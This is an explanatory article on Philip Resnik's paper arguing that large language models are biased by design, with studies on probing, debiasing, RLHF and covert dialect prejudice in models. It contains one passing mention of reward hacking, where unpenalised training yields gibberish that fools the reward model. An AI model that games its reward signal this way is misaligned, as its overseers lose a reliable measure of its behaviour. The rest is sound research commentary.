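# Philip Resnik's paper "Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models"

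## The paper, its thesis and its definition of bias

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025) is a position paper by Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland. It argues for a view and reports no new experiments. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on an enormous body of mostly human-written text and can produce plausible new text. Many studies have found that they reproduce stereotypes about race, gender and other group memberships. Researchers usually attribute this to stereotypes in the training text and try to correct the model after training. Resnik accepts the explanation but argues that the correction cannot succeed, because language models are designed to absorb such patterns.

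Resnik holds a joint appointment in the University of Maryland's linguistics department and its Institute for Advanced Computer Studies. The Association for Computational Linguistics made him a fellow in 2020, in part for work on "symbolic-statistical methods", which combine explicit knowledge about language with statistics drawn from text. Much of his complaint in the paper is that the field has dropped the explicit knowledge and kept only the statistics.

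### The thesis and the two goals

Resnik writes that harmful biases are "thoroughly baked into what LLMs are". Language models are built to match the statistics of human text, he argues, and one that does this well will also pick up much of what lies behind the text, including prejudices. He uses three statements about nurses to illustrate that the statistics don't distinguish patterns people may acceptably act on from those they may not. He concludes that later training can adjust a model's behaviour but can't reliably find and remove the harmful part.

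When Resnik calls bias "inevitable" in his abstract, he is speaking of LLMs as developers currently design them. A footnote extends the argument to future models only as long as they still contain a language model and are still trained on large quantities of human text that includes human prejudices. So he is claiming that bias follows from a particular design, and the claim might not apply to a different one.

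Resnik opens the paper with the fable of the scorpion and the frog. A scorpion asks a frog to carry it across a river and promises not to sting, since both would then drown. Halfway across, it stings the frog anyway and explains that this is in its nature. The paper's conclusion ends with the sentence "It's in their nature." The fable slightly overstates the thesis, because the scorpion cannot change, whereas Resnik, replying to the objection that people are biased too, points out that LLM bias is a fact about a design and that designs can change.

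Resnik's primary goal is to provoke thoughtful discussion of how bias relates to the fundamental properties of language models. Persuading readers is secondary, and he counts the primary goal as met if they find the issue worth debating, whether or not they agree with him. In a footnote, he jokes that reviewers who disagree should therefore accept the paper. The paper did draw some early discussion. *Stochastic parrots extended*, a June 2024 post on the well-known linguistics blog Language Log, received 33 comments, and Resnik joined the thread to say that he was keeping track of them for his revisions. Persuading readers is harder than starting a discussion, and it depends on the steps of his argument.

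### Publication history and contents

Resnik posted a preprint under the same title on arXiv on 19 June 2024 (Resnik 2024), noting that it was under review and giving an email address for private feedback. *Computational Linguistics* received its version on 1 January 2025, accepted it on 4 March and published it on 9 September in volume 51, number 3, pages 885 to 906. The acknowledgements also thank reviewers at a sister journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

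The journal version has nine sections. After the introduction, Resnik defines bias, then says what LLMs are models of, then asks what underlies the human text they imitate. The fifth section uses the nurse example to argue that the problem is one of principle. The sixth discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that adjusts a model toward outputs people rated as better, and the seventh suggests where a redesign might start. The eighth is the conclusion, and the ninth, "Post-Conclusions Discussion", answers objections from reviewers and from colleagues Resnik approached because he expected them to disagree.

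The journal version adds a section defining bias, which was not among the preprint's eight, so a reader in 2024 had to infer from the examples what Resnik meant by the word. It also adds the finding known as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow harmful task made it behave badly on unrelated ones. Of its two new replies to objections, one concedes that systematic studies of real-world harm from LLM bias are surprisingly hard to find, and the other answers the charge of pessimism. Resnik also softened his answer to the question of what evidence would convince him that a model's internal encodings were free of harmful bias. In 2024 he wrote that this should not be "solely or even primarily" an empirical question, and in 2025 he cut "or even primarily".

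In the preprint, Resnik blamed the phrase "stochastic parrot" for spreading the misperception that LLMs merely mimic their training data. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and describes a system that strings words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. In the journal version, Resnik still rejects the mimicry view but no longer mentions parrots. His argument requires that LLMs generalise far beyond the surface of their text, because a system that only stitched phrases together would repeat prejudiced sentences without acquiring anything like a prejudice. Language Log described his paper as extending ideas implicit in the 2021 one, which was fair regarding the worry about bias, but Resnik had distanced himself from the parrot image of how the models work.

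### What a language model is

Resnik spends a section on notation to establish that LLMs "are, in fact, just language models", a much older kind of object. He treats a language L as a probability distribution Pr_L(w), which gives every possible string of words w = w₁ … wₙ its probability of occurring in real text. A language model M is a second distribution, Pr_M(w), built to approximate the first. This definition is equivalent to the familiar description of an LLM as a program that predicts the next word, because by the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. Resnik gives this reason in a preprint footnote that the journal version omits.

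What makes a model good, on this account, is closeness to the real distribution, and the measure of closeness is relative entropy, also called KL divergence:

D(Pr_L || Pr_M) = Σ Pr_L(w) · ln [ Pr_L(w) / Pr_M(w) ]

The sum runs over all strings. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Nobody knows the true distribution Pr_L, so developers cannot compute relative entropy. They use cross-entropy instead, which in practice is the average of −ln Pr_M(w) over a very large sample of real text. Cross-entropy equals relative entropy plus a term that depends only on the language, so lowering one lowers the other.

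A model that is less prejudiced than real text is in error by the standard that defines a good language model. Suppose that in real text an insulting adjective follows the name of some group 10% of the time. A model that also gives the insult a probability of 10% has a relative entropy of zero on this choice. A model that gives it a probability of 1% has a relative entropy of about 0.14 nats, and training will push it back toward 10%.

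Resnik then adds hidden events x, which in a generative model are assumed to give rise to the observable words w. The full model is therefore a joint distribution Pr(x, w). In a hidden Markov model, an older and simpler type, the hidden events are moves from one unobserved state to another, each of which emits a word. For human text, x stands for whatever goes on in the people who write, including grammar and everyday physics but also stereotypes, extreme nationalism and a readiness to treat misinformation as fact. A model need not reproduce the human x exactly to match the words, but Resnik thinks it would be "shocking" if models this good at matching them had not captured important parts of it. He offers this as a reasonable expectation and does not prove it. LLMs have far more training text, far more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and more sophisticated architectures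 than earlier language models, and each of these differences makes the expectation more plausible.

Resnik's later commentary on a paper by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald seems to conflict with this argument. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik 2026) denies that LLMs are good models of human cognition. It imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and asks why anyone would expect the machinery in their heads to correspond to ours. The same reasoning would give us cause to doubt that an LLM's x resembles the human one. The two positions are compatible, provided the 2025 argument claims only that models acquire the content of human associations, such as a link between a group and laziness, which is all it needs to account for bias, and leaves open whether they process that content as a brain does.

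### Which models the definition fits

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training an LLM, the model learns to predict a huge body of mostly human-written text. Post-training is all later training, including RLHF, that adjusts the model's behaviour. Resnik's definition describes the result of pre-training almost exactly, but it describes a finished commercial chatbot less well, because developers have deliberately used post-training to move the chatbot away from the human distribution.

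*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a pre-trained model and a post-trained counterpart from the same provider. The study tested how well each model's probabilities predicted some 10,000 real human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The pre-trained model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The advantage reversed in one-shot games and in choices between lotteries, where post-trained models won by about four to one and two to one respectively. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models from the behaviour people exhibit toward the behaviour they endorse. Their data cover strategic choices, not prejudice, but suggest that "approximates what humans do" describes a model less well after post-training than before it.

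Malvina Nissim, a computational linguist at Groningen, draws the same conclusion from Resnik's title in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026). She suggests that if LLMs are biased because they are language models, then perhaps extensive post-training makes them "somewhat less 'Language Models'". The remark is half joking, but it identifies a real gap in the argument. Resnik's definition supports his thesis only for pre-trained models. To extend it to the products people use, he also needs to claim that post-training leaves the inherited structure largely in place, and he argues for that separately. One revision suggests that he saw the gap. The preprint said that LLMs have no basis for telling acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones. The corresponding sentence in the journal version locates that failure in "massive pre-training", although the broader claim about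 LLMs remains earlier in the same paragraph.

### Bias in three stages

Resnik observes that it is surprisingly difficult to find an agreed definition of bias in writing about AI. He builds his own using a procedure that Robert Adcock and David Collier developed in political science, which moves from a loose idea to something measurable in three stages.

Resnik starts with a loose background concept of bias, in which an LLM produces potentially harmful outputs such as discriminatory decisions, language that perpetuates generalisations about groups, or analyses that rest on unrepresentative data. To make this more systematic, he turns to a psychology dictionary, which defines bias as partiality, "an inclination or predisposition for or against something". He keeps two elements of this definition, that there is a choice and that information from before the specific situation influences it.

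The last stage is a formula. Let f be anything that can have biases, a person or a machine, which takes an input a and produces an output o. Write P(o) for the probabilities of its outputs when one ignores the input, and P(o|a) for the probabilities once it has taken the input into account. (The printed version also carries a symbol X for the internal structure of f, which plays no part in what follows.) Then

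B = D( P(o|a) || P(o) )⁻¹

The exponent makes B the reciprocal of the divergence, so B is large when the input makes little difference. For example, a loan officer might approve half of all applications. If a strong application raises the chance of approval to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats and B is about 2.7. For a colleague whose chance of approving it rises only from 50% to 55%, B is about 200. If no application can change an officer's chance of approval, B is infinite, which fits the ordinary idea of a closed mind.

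Bias in the sense of B is neutral. Predispositions are everywhere, and Resnik cites long-standing research in which they are useful or indispensable: a learner with no prior leanings cannot generalise from limited examples, and mental shortcuts often serve people well. In *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, an interview with the university's news site, Maryland Today, he likewise said that biases are "not always bad" and that people cannot operate entirely without them. The paper also says that any useful function will have bias in this sense, because a function that pays little attention to its inputs is no good. This reason fits poorly with Resnik's formula, in which attention to the inputs makes B smaller. The research on learning supports his conclusion better.

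Resnik calls bias harmful when a choice is influenced by information that is normatively unacceptable to use for it, meaning that the moral or social standards for that case rule out using the information, regardless of the statistics. His main example is membership of a legally protected group. He does not specify in general which information is unacceptable to use, and holds that his argument does not require him to.

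In the Language Log thread, Resnik used the example of a bank loan. He wrote that even if members of some group default more often, a bank may not refuse an applicant solely on that ground. He tentatively traced the fault to ignoring everything else about the applicant. The published definition is stricter because it counts any influence of the forbidden information as bias, even if the bank also weighs income and credit history. The stricter definition suits LLMs better, since an LLM responds to its whole input and rarely to a group label alone.

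The formula for harmful bias compares the outputs of f with and without the forbidden information:

B_h = D( P(o|r_f(a)) || P(o|r_n(a)) )⁻¹

r_f(a) is the representation of the input that f uses, and r_n(a) is the same representation with the unacceptable information removed. This is the right comparison, but the exponent is a mistake. Suppose a system approves an application with a probability of 80% when it has no information about the applicant's group. The table shows how the score changes as the influence of group information shrinks.

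| Approval with group information | Approval without it | Divergence D (nats) | B_h as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 79% | 80% | 0.0003 | about 3,200 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | infinite |

In the top row, knowing the group lowers the applicant's probability by 30 percentage points, yet the harmful-bias score is the lowest of the three. The nearly neutral system scores about 700 times higher, and a system that ignores the group scores as infinitely biased. This ranking is the reverse of what the verbal definition implies. The inverse belongs in B, where a small divergence means that f has ignored evidence it should have used, but not in B_h, where it means that f has ignored information it should have ignored. Without the exponent, B_h is the plain divergence, which ranks the three systems correctly.

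The slip doesn't affect the rest of the paper. Resnik never computes B_h, and his later sections rest on the verbal definition, under which a system is harmfully biased to the extent that unacceptable information shapes what it does. Anyone measuring harmful bias this way would have to drop the exponent. The harder step would be deciding what r_n(a) should leave out, and two people with different norms could give the same model different scores.

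## The nurse example and whether text can separate meaning from stereotype

Resnik's central argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train a language model to match the distribution of human text.
2. A model that matches the text well captures much of the latent structure behind it, meaning the unobserved causes of what people write.
3. That latent structure includes prejudices as well as grammar and everyday knowledge.
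4. Nothing in the training objective marks the prejudices off from the rest.
5. A well-trained model therefore absorbs both and has no basis for telling them apart.

The claim that nothing in text sets prejudices apart from other associations is the most contentious. Resnik finds an early version of it in a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who recovered human-like associations from the statistics of text. The same statistics yielded morally neutral associations, such as attitudes to insects and flowers, as well as associations that concerned race or gender, or simply reflected which jobs men and women held.

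### How a model links words that never meet

A model in training receives only strings of words, so the premise about latent structure requires some way for the model to infer that structure from them. The simplest evidence that two words are related is that they occur near each other more often than they would by chance. Resnik argues that LLMs go further because they compress what they learn. They develop representations, internal numerical encodings that summarise many contexts, and words with similar surroundings end up with related representations even if they never occur together. He traces the idea to a 1997 paper by Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais on Latent Semantic Analysis, an early technique for compressing word statistics.

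Resnik illustrates what he calls second-order co-occurrence with *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which rarely appear in the same text. Victor Hugo's novel centres on the Paris rebellion of 1832, in which about 3,000 insurgents fought some 60,000 troops. At Thermopylae in 480 BCE, a force famous for its 300 Spartans met a vastly larger Persian army. Writers on either subject often use the word "outnumbered", which is evidence of a connection between the two. Longer chains of co-occurrence also provide such evidence, and a model can build new connections on those it has already formed.

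A model can learn a prejudice in the same way. If writers often mention a neighbourhood alongside debt, and debt alongside dishonesty, a model may associate the neighbourhood's residents with dishonesty even though no sentence in its training text accuses them of it. Deleting the openly prejudiced sentences would not remove that association.

### Three statements about nurses

Resnik uses three statements, all statistically true in the United States today, to show what the statistics leave out.

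| Statement | Why it is true | May one act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker | It is part of what "nurse" means | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work | It happens to be so at present | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion | It happens to be so at present | In many contexts, no |

Calling someone a nurse while denying that they work in healthcare is a contradiction, apart from exceptions such as a nurse on medical leave. The statements about clothing are contingent facts, which happen to be true but aren't part of the word's meaning. There is nothing wrong with a person or an AI system treating blue work clothes as a clue to someone's job. But Resnik considers it inappropriate to guess that a party guest wearing a dress is more likely to be a nurse than one wearing a suit, even when the statistics support the guess.

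In text, these facts all appear as frequencies. "Nurse" occurs far more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what the word means. It also occurs far more often in sentences with "she" or "her", but that is because most nurses today are women. Resnik argues that pre-training cannot distinguish these observations, because a model is evaluated only on the probabilities it assigns.

The nurse example contains two distinctions. The first is between facts that belong to the word's meaning, such as working in healthcare, and contingent facts, such as wearing blue clothing. The second is between contingent facts that are acceptable to act on, such as wearing blue clothing, and those that are not, such as wearing a dress. Resnik defines harmful bias by what is unacceptable to use, so it depends on the second distinction. A model that perfectly separated meanings from contingent facts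 would still group blue clothing with dresses.

A word's meaning is not always a reliable guide to which inferences are acceptable either. "Widow" means a woman whose husband has died, yet a US lender may not hold an applicant's sex or marital status against her. Conversely, a dress-hire shop near a hospital could use the statistic about nurses to plan its stock without wronging anyone. Acceptability depends on the decision, as Resnik concedes with the phrase "in many contexts". A fixed label on the association between nurses and dresses would therefore not be enough, because a model would need to represent which norms apply to which decisions.

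### Why a justified guess might still be wrong

Readers of Language Log argued over the party example in June 2024. One commenter, Philip Taylor, asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if the statistics justified it. He cited British figures showing that women made up 91% of the nursing and midwifery workforce and that male consultant surgeons outnumbered female ones by about eight to one. These figures imply that about 89% of the women at a party with equal numbers of nurses and surgeons would be nurses. Taylor extended the reasoning to police stops, writing that if random checks found drugs or weapons more often in one group's cars, the police would be justified in stopping that group more often.

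Gregory Kusnick replied that a probability about an individual only measures one's own ignorance, which a guest can fix by asking people what they do. Taylor agreed that nobody should conclude that a particular woman is a nurse, but that concession doesn't affect his claim about likelihood. A commenter called Anubis Bard objected instead that such assumptions help perpetuate a sexist past whether or not they are accurate. This objection is harder for Taylor to answer because better statistics would not remove the harm.

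Resnik conceded in the thread that likelihood was "at minimum a subtler point", and used the example of a bank loan to explain why it might still be a problem. The probability Pr(default | G) depends only on the applicant's group, G, while Pr(default | G, A, B, C) also depends on other facts about the applicant, such as income or credit history. Using Pr(default | G) averages over A, B and C, which amounts to treating the group as the only property that matters. Resnik suggested that this is what makes it wrong, but noted twice that he had not finished thinking it through.

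The suggestion needs more work, because averaging over everything else is just as crude when the group is "people who wear blue to work", which Resnik considers acceptable. Another commenter, Jarek Weckwerth, asked why such averaging is fine for some groups and not for others. The suggestion also doesn't cover a bank that uses all its information. Suppose two applicants have identical finances, but the bank's model puts their risk of default at 4% and 6% because they are of different races. The bank would be discriminating if it refused the second applicant on that basis, even though it discarded no information. The published definition of harmful bias does cover this case, but Resnik never answers Weckwerth's question in the paper, and the sentence about the party is almost the same as in the preprint.

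This gap weakens Resnik's account of why bias is wrong more than it weakens his argument about LLMs. If frequencies cannot explain why race is off limits and blue clothing is not, a system that learns only frequencies seems to lack the explanation too. Weckwerth thought no system could learn such taboos from data alone, and that people acquire them through acculturation. But acculturation leaves a written record, including the Language Log thread, where people argue about which statistics one may act on.

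### Whether human text marks the difference

Written text includes dictionaries, discrimination law, etiquette columns and complaints from female doctors whom patients mistook for nurses. Resnik's premise is that a model that matches text well captures what is in people's heads. If so, it should capture their knowledge of definitions and norms as well as their prejudices. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes expressed a similar doubt, writing that it was "not so clear" to him that LLMs cannot tell patterns of meaning from statistical generalisations.

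How much this objection matters depends on which of three claims one takes Resnik to be making:

- The training objective does not reward the distinction.
- The trained model does not represent the distinction.
- The model represents the distinction but does not reliably act on it.

The claim about the objective is true only in a narrow sense. Cross-entropy has no term for acceptability, but it has no term for grammar either, and Resnik includes syntax among the things behind human text that models capture. Models learn syntax because it helps them predict words, and learning norms helps too. A model will better predict the end of "a bank may not refuse a loan because of an applicant's..." if it assigns "race" a higher probability than "income". The objective therefore rewards the distinction wherever the wording depends on it, and the lack of a dedicated term does not show that a trained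 model lacks it.

Resnik's argument needs the stronger claim about representation. In the closing discussion, he admits that he has not proved it, but says that he has argued for it carefully and that anyone who disagrees must offer a convincing counter-argument or valid evidence. Asking a model to make the distinction is not valid evidence in his view, because biases can persist even when the model gives unbiased answers to direct questions. Elsewhere he recalls the lawyer who checked a case that ChatGPT had invented by asking ChatGPT whether it was real.

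This puts too much of the burden of proof on the objector. Resnik claims that it is impossible for LLMs to distinguish the patterns (they have "no way" to do so), and the comparison with grammar is a counter-argument from his own premises. His rule about evidence is sound for the claim about action, since a model's answer to a question about norms reveals little about its behaviour when nobody asks, but it is too strict for the claim about representation. A network computes its answers from its internal states, so if its answers consistently separate definitional from contingent statements, something in those states must differ too. The experimenter then has to rule out a simpler difference, such as how common each property is.

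Resnik also conjectures that someone could formalize his argument by adapting a proof about hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to produce falsehoods. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, and How to Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues that in the standard set-up the truth or falsity of sentences is "not statistically identified". A quantity is unidentified if different values of it would produce the same data, so no amount of data could settle which value is right. A model cannot condition its output on something its data don't determine. Resnik thinks the proof is promising for bias because factuality and conventional meaning are closely related. Nobody appears to have published such an adaptation as of December 2026.

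The analogy with factuality may work against Resnik. Whether a sentence about a lighthouse is true depends on the lighthouse, which is outside the text, but what "nurse" means depends on how English speakers use the word, and a training corpus is a huge sample of that use. Text is also good evidence of which norms people hold, but weaker evidence of which are right, since it contains both Taylor's view of police stops and the views of those who reject it. It therefore looks more feasible to prove that the correct norm can't be identified from text than to prove the same about meaning, though the proof would apply equally to a human who had only the text.

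### What tests with generic statements found

Psychologists have debated a claim similar to Resnik's premise. Generic statements, such as "airplanes have wings", attribute a property to a kind without specifying how many members have it. Some of these properties seem to belong to the kind in principle, while others, such as carrying passengers, are merely common. Sentences about both types of property have the same form, so some psychologists have argued that people cannot learn the difference by association.

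Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models can make this distinction. They first published the work at a 2024 conference and posted it online in July 2026. They had 84 people rate the truth of 208 generic statements from −3 to +3, with and without an added explanation such as "because they are airplanes". That explanation lowered the average rating for the statement about airplanes' wings only from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered the rating for the one about passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The raters also estimated how common each property is within its kind, called its prevalence.

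Hu and colleagues measured the similarity between the representations of the thing and the property in six small models, with between 11 million and 125 million parameters. Principled properties scored higher than statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared once they controlled for prevalence. These models' representations seemed to reflect little more than which properties are common. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently, by asking them the question that human raters had answered. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's ratings barely predicted which type a property belonged to (t = 2.05, where values above about 2 conventionally count as significant), while GPT-4's predicted it strongly (t = 5.18).

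The GPT-4 result is evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot make the distinction, but it is weaker evidence against Resnik's argument about pre-training. It comes from asking the model, which Resnik does not accept as evidence. OpenAI had also post-trained GPT-4, so the distinction might have come partly from human feedback. The small models faced a different test, so scale alone may not explain why GPT-4's results differed from theirs. Most importantly, the study concerned the difference between healthcare and blue clothing and did not test whether a model can tell an acceptable generalisation from an unacceptable one.

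A follow-up with newer models partly answers the complaint about asking models. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that all twelve models they tested rated properties that are part of what a kind is as more characteristic of it than properties that are merely common. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers also found an internal direction for how characteristic a property is, and pushed each model's state along that direction while the model judged a statement. One unit of push raised the acceptability rating by 0.18 to 1.52 points, while a push in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. These models therefore contain the information, and it can influence their judgments. But all six had received post-training, and Abassy and colleagues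 leave generics about social groups to future work.

### Evidence from inside the models

Gender offers a test closer to Resnik's concern, because some words indicate it by definition and others only by stereotype. A model should predict "he" after "the king laughed because", but nothing in "the salesperson laughed because" justifies the same prediction. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) present 2DAMA, a method that edits a pre-trained model to remove the stereotypical signal and keep the factual one. In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, they found factual gender concentrated in a few strong dimensions of the representation and stereotypes spread over many weak ones. But the two signals overlap, and across the twelve layers they edited, the method erased between 54% and 69% of the factual signal along with about 99% of the stereotypical one.

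*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) separated stereotype from factual gender more cleanly with a method called SPLICE. It transforms the model's last layer so that a linear classifier can no longer recover the stereotype, while preserving the layer's statistical relationship with factual gender. The table shows how much a one-point rise in a word's stereotype score or factual gender score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no effect.

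| Model | Stereotype, before | Stereotype, after | Factual, before | Factual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 13.43 |

The stereotype effect almost vanished and even reversed slightly. The factual effect grew in both Llama 2 models and fell by about 30% in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. Still, if the representations did not distinguish definitional from stereotypical gender, neither method could have removed one while keeping a substantial part of the other. However, both methods depend on people to label which words are stereotyped. They show that someone who already knows the difference can find it in the model, but not that the model treats stereotypes as something to avoid.

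Other researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) gave three models short stories that contradicted a stereotype, followed by either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. Their probes distinguished the two answers with peak scores of 0.845 to 0.899 out of 1. Control probes with shuffled labels scored about 0.5. Since the stereotyped answer was also wrong in these stories, the probes may have detected a mismatch with the evidence more than a stereotype.

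The same study bears on whether models act on the information they represent. The probes worked best in the middle layers, but the layers' estimated influence on the output peaked at the very end, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. One story made clear that a grandson, not his grandfather, was struggling with a taxi app. Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish, but chose the grandfather in Dutch. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure separately whether information is present in a model and whether it influences the output.

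Probe scores can also mislead. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that detect which social group a text concerns. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random text about one group above a random text about the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If only a share α of the texts contains any clue to the group, and s measures how far apart the model places the two groups, the best possible score is

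AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last term covers pairs in which neither text has a clue and the probe can only guess. When the separation is very large, the formula reduces to ½ + α − α²/2. With clues in every text, the score is 1. With clues in 30% of them, it cannot exceed about 0.755, even though the model separates the groups perfectly. A weak result may therefore reflect a weak test, and a near-perfect result on artificial sentence pairs says little about ordinary text. The failure of the small models in the study by Hu and colleagues calls for similar caution, because similarity between two representations is a blunt measure.

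*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides evidence about norms themselves from three models without post-training. The study trained probes for six areas of morality, including care, fairness and loyalty. The resulting directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated), compared with 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts. Pre-training alone thus seems to give a model some organised encoding of moral content, as one would expect from the objection that people write about norms. But the probes had only 64 training examples for each area, and they separated moral sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson also could not rule out that the shared component reflects emotional charge. None of these experiments made the comparison Resnik's premise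 most depends on, between equally common contingent facts that differ in whether one may act on them, such as those about blue work clothes and party dresses.

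## Whether later training can remove the bias

Resnik accepts that post-training makes chatbots behave better, but denies that it removes the underlying bias. He focuses on RLHF, the dominant technique, but believes his argument applies to every other method of reducing bias that researchers are exploring.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a pre-trained model, whose parameters he calls θ, and proceeds in four steps:

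1. The model generates sample responses for its intended uses, such as answering questions or summarising documents.
2. People label the responses as good or bad, or rank them.
3. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new response.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters from θ to θ′, so that responses with high predicted ratings become more likely.

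Developers can then repeat the cycle with the updated model.

The last step usually includes a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. In its common form, training maximises the average, over the responses y that the new model produces, of

r(y) − β · ln [ Pr_θ′(y) / Pr_θ(y) ]

where r(y) is the predicted rating and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the relative entropy between the new model and the old one. Without the penalty, training can produce gibberish that happens to fool the reward model into giving a high score.

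The ideal solution to this problem makes Pr_θ′(y) proportional to Pr_θ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Suppose a pre-trained model completes a sentence with an insult 10% of the time, and raters score the insult one point below the alternative. With β = 1, the insult's probability falls to 3.9%, and with β = 0.2 it falls to about 0.07%. Training can therefore nearly eliminate a bias that raters notice, despite the penalty. But if raters score two responses equally, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as it was after pre-training, so a prejudice that raters overlook survives. Real training only approximates this solution, because a change made for one response affects others.

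### Resnik's four objections

Pre-trained models take their biases from the language of a huge number of people. Resnik argues that RLHF replaces these with the biases of a far smaller number of raters, who follow the developers' instructions. OpenAI's instructions in 2022, for example, listed "writing sexual or violent content if it's not asked for" as potentially harmful. Raters will disagree about what that covers, and words that are acceptable within a marginalised group may be offensive elsewhere. This shows that RLHF cannot make a model neutral, but not that the new biases are as harmful as the old ones. Any standard of harm has to come from somebody, and anti-discrimination law is also the work of relatively few people.

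Resnik also objects that norms can change faster than models. In the Depression era, Americans stigmatised people who wore eyeglasses, which is hard to imagine today. Norms about shaking hands changed within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas companies typically release commercial LLMs several months to a year apart. But any system that has to follow current norms faces this difficulty, including one whose designers write the norms in explicitly. It is also a reason to repeat post-training often, which costs much less than repeating pre-training.

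Resnik bases a more specific objection on the penalty. Developers want to push the model away from structure that carries harmful bias, but pushing too hard would damage the structure that makes the model useful. If developers dropped the penalty, which they could do, the objective would no longer pull the model back toward its pre-trained state, and this part of his argument would fail. His conclusion about overlooked prejudices would mostly still hold, because a reward that scores two responses equally does not push training to correct the balance between them.

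Finally, Resnik objects that no mitigation method lets developers see clearly what has changed inside the model. If they removed one hidden problem, they could not tell whether another lay deeper or had "shifted sideways". He compares reducing bias to squeezing a balloon, where pressure on one part makes another bulge. This implies that reducing bias in one place will increase it in another, which is a stronger claim than that some bias will remain.

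### Racism that appears only through dialect

Resnik relies most heavily on a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They adapted the matched-guise technique, which psychologists developed around 1960 to study attitudes to language. In the original technique, listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker's character. Hofmann and colleagues gave LLMs tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, each in a prompt such as "a person who says ... is". They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives. Because the meaning stayed the same, they could attribute differences to dialect.

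When the prompt named African Americans, models with post-training offered adjectives such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". When the prompt used the dialect instead, most models made associations more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s, according to the summary in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026). Larger models were no better, and RLHF widened the gap between overt and covert bias by improving what models said about the group while leaving the associations with dialect in place. One would expect this if raters penalise openly racist statements but never see the judgments that dialect triggers. These results are evidence that bias persists, but weaker evidence that it moves elsewhere as the balloon image suggests.

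Newer models show a similar split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 rated writers less hireable when the same self-introduction was in African American English, with "yes" answers falling by 31 percentage points on average. When only the name differed, all 19 rated people with Black names more hireable, by an average of 3 points, though most still rated them less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the form of discrimination that auditors check most often, but did not test that explanation.

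Abdullah and Orji extended the matched-guise method to Nigeria. They used 260 sentences, each in four versions: Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten models with publicly downloadable weights assigned probabilities to adjectives describing the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Abdullah and Orji report that all ten penalised both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, although only nine did in some of the three settings. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after Standard American English, and about 13% more probable after Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, made them less probable.

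These averages are small, and only modestly larger than the differences from changing a speaker's favourite colour. The adjectives that became more probable are more informative. For neighbours, "shady" rose most after African American English and "foreign" after Pidgin. But some of the Pidgin result may reflect unfamiliarity more than prejudice. Pidgin was much harder for the models to predict than Standard American English, and it made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for roommates. The Nigerian versions were also written by an LLM, then checked by two native speakers.

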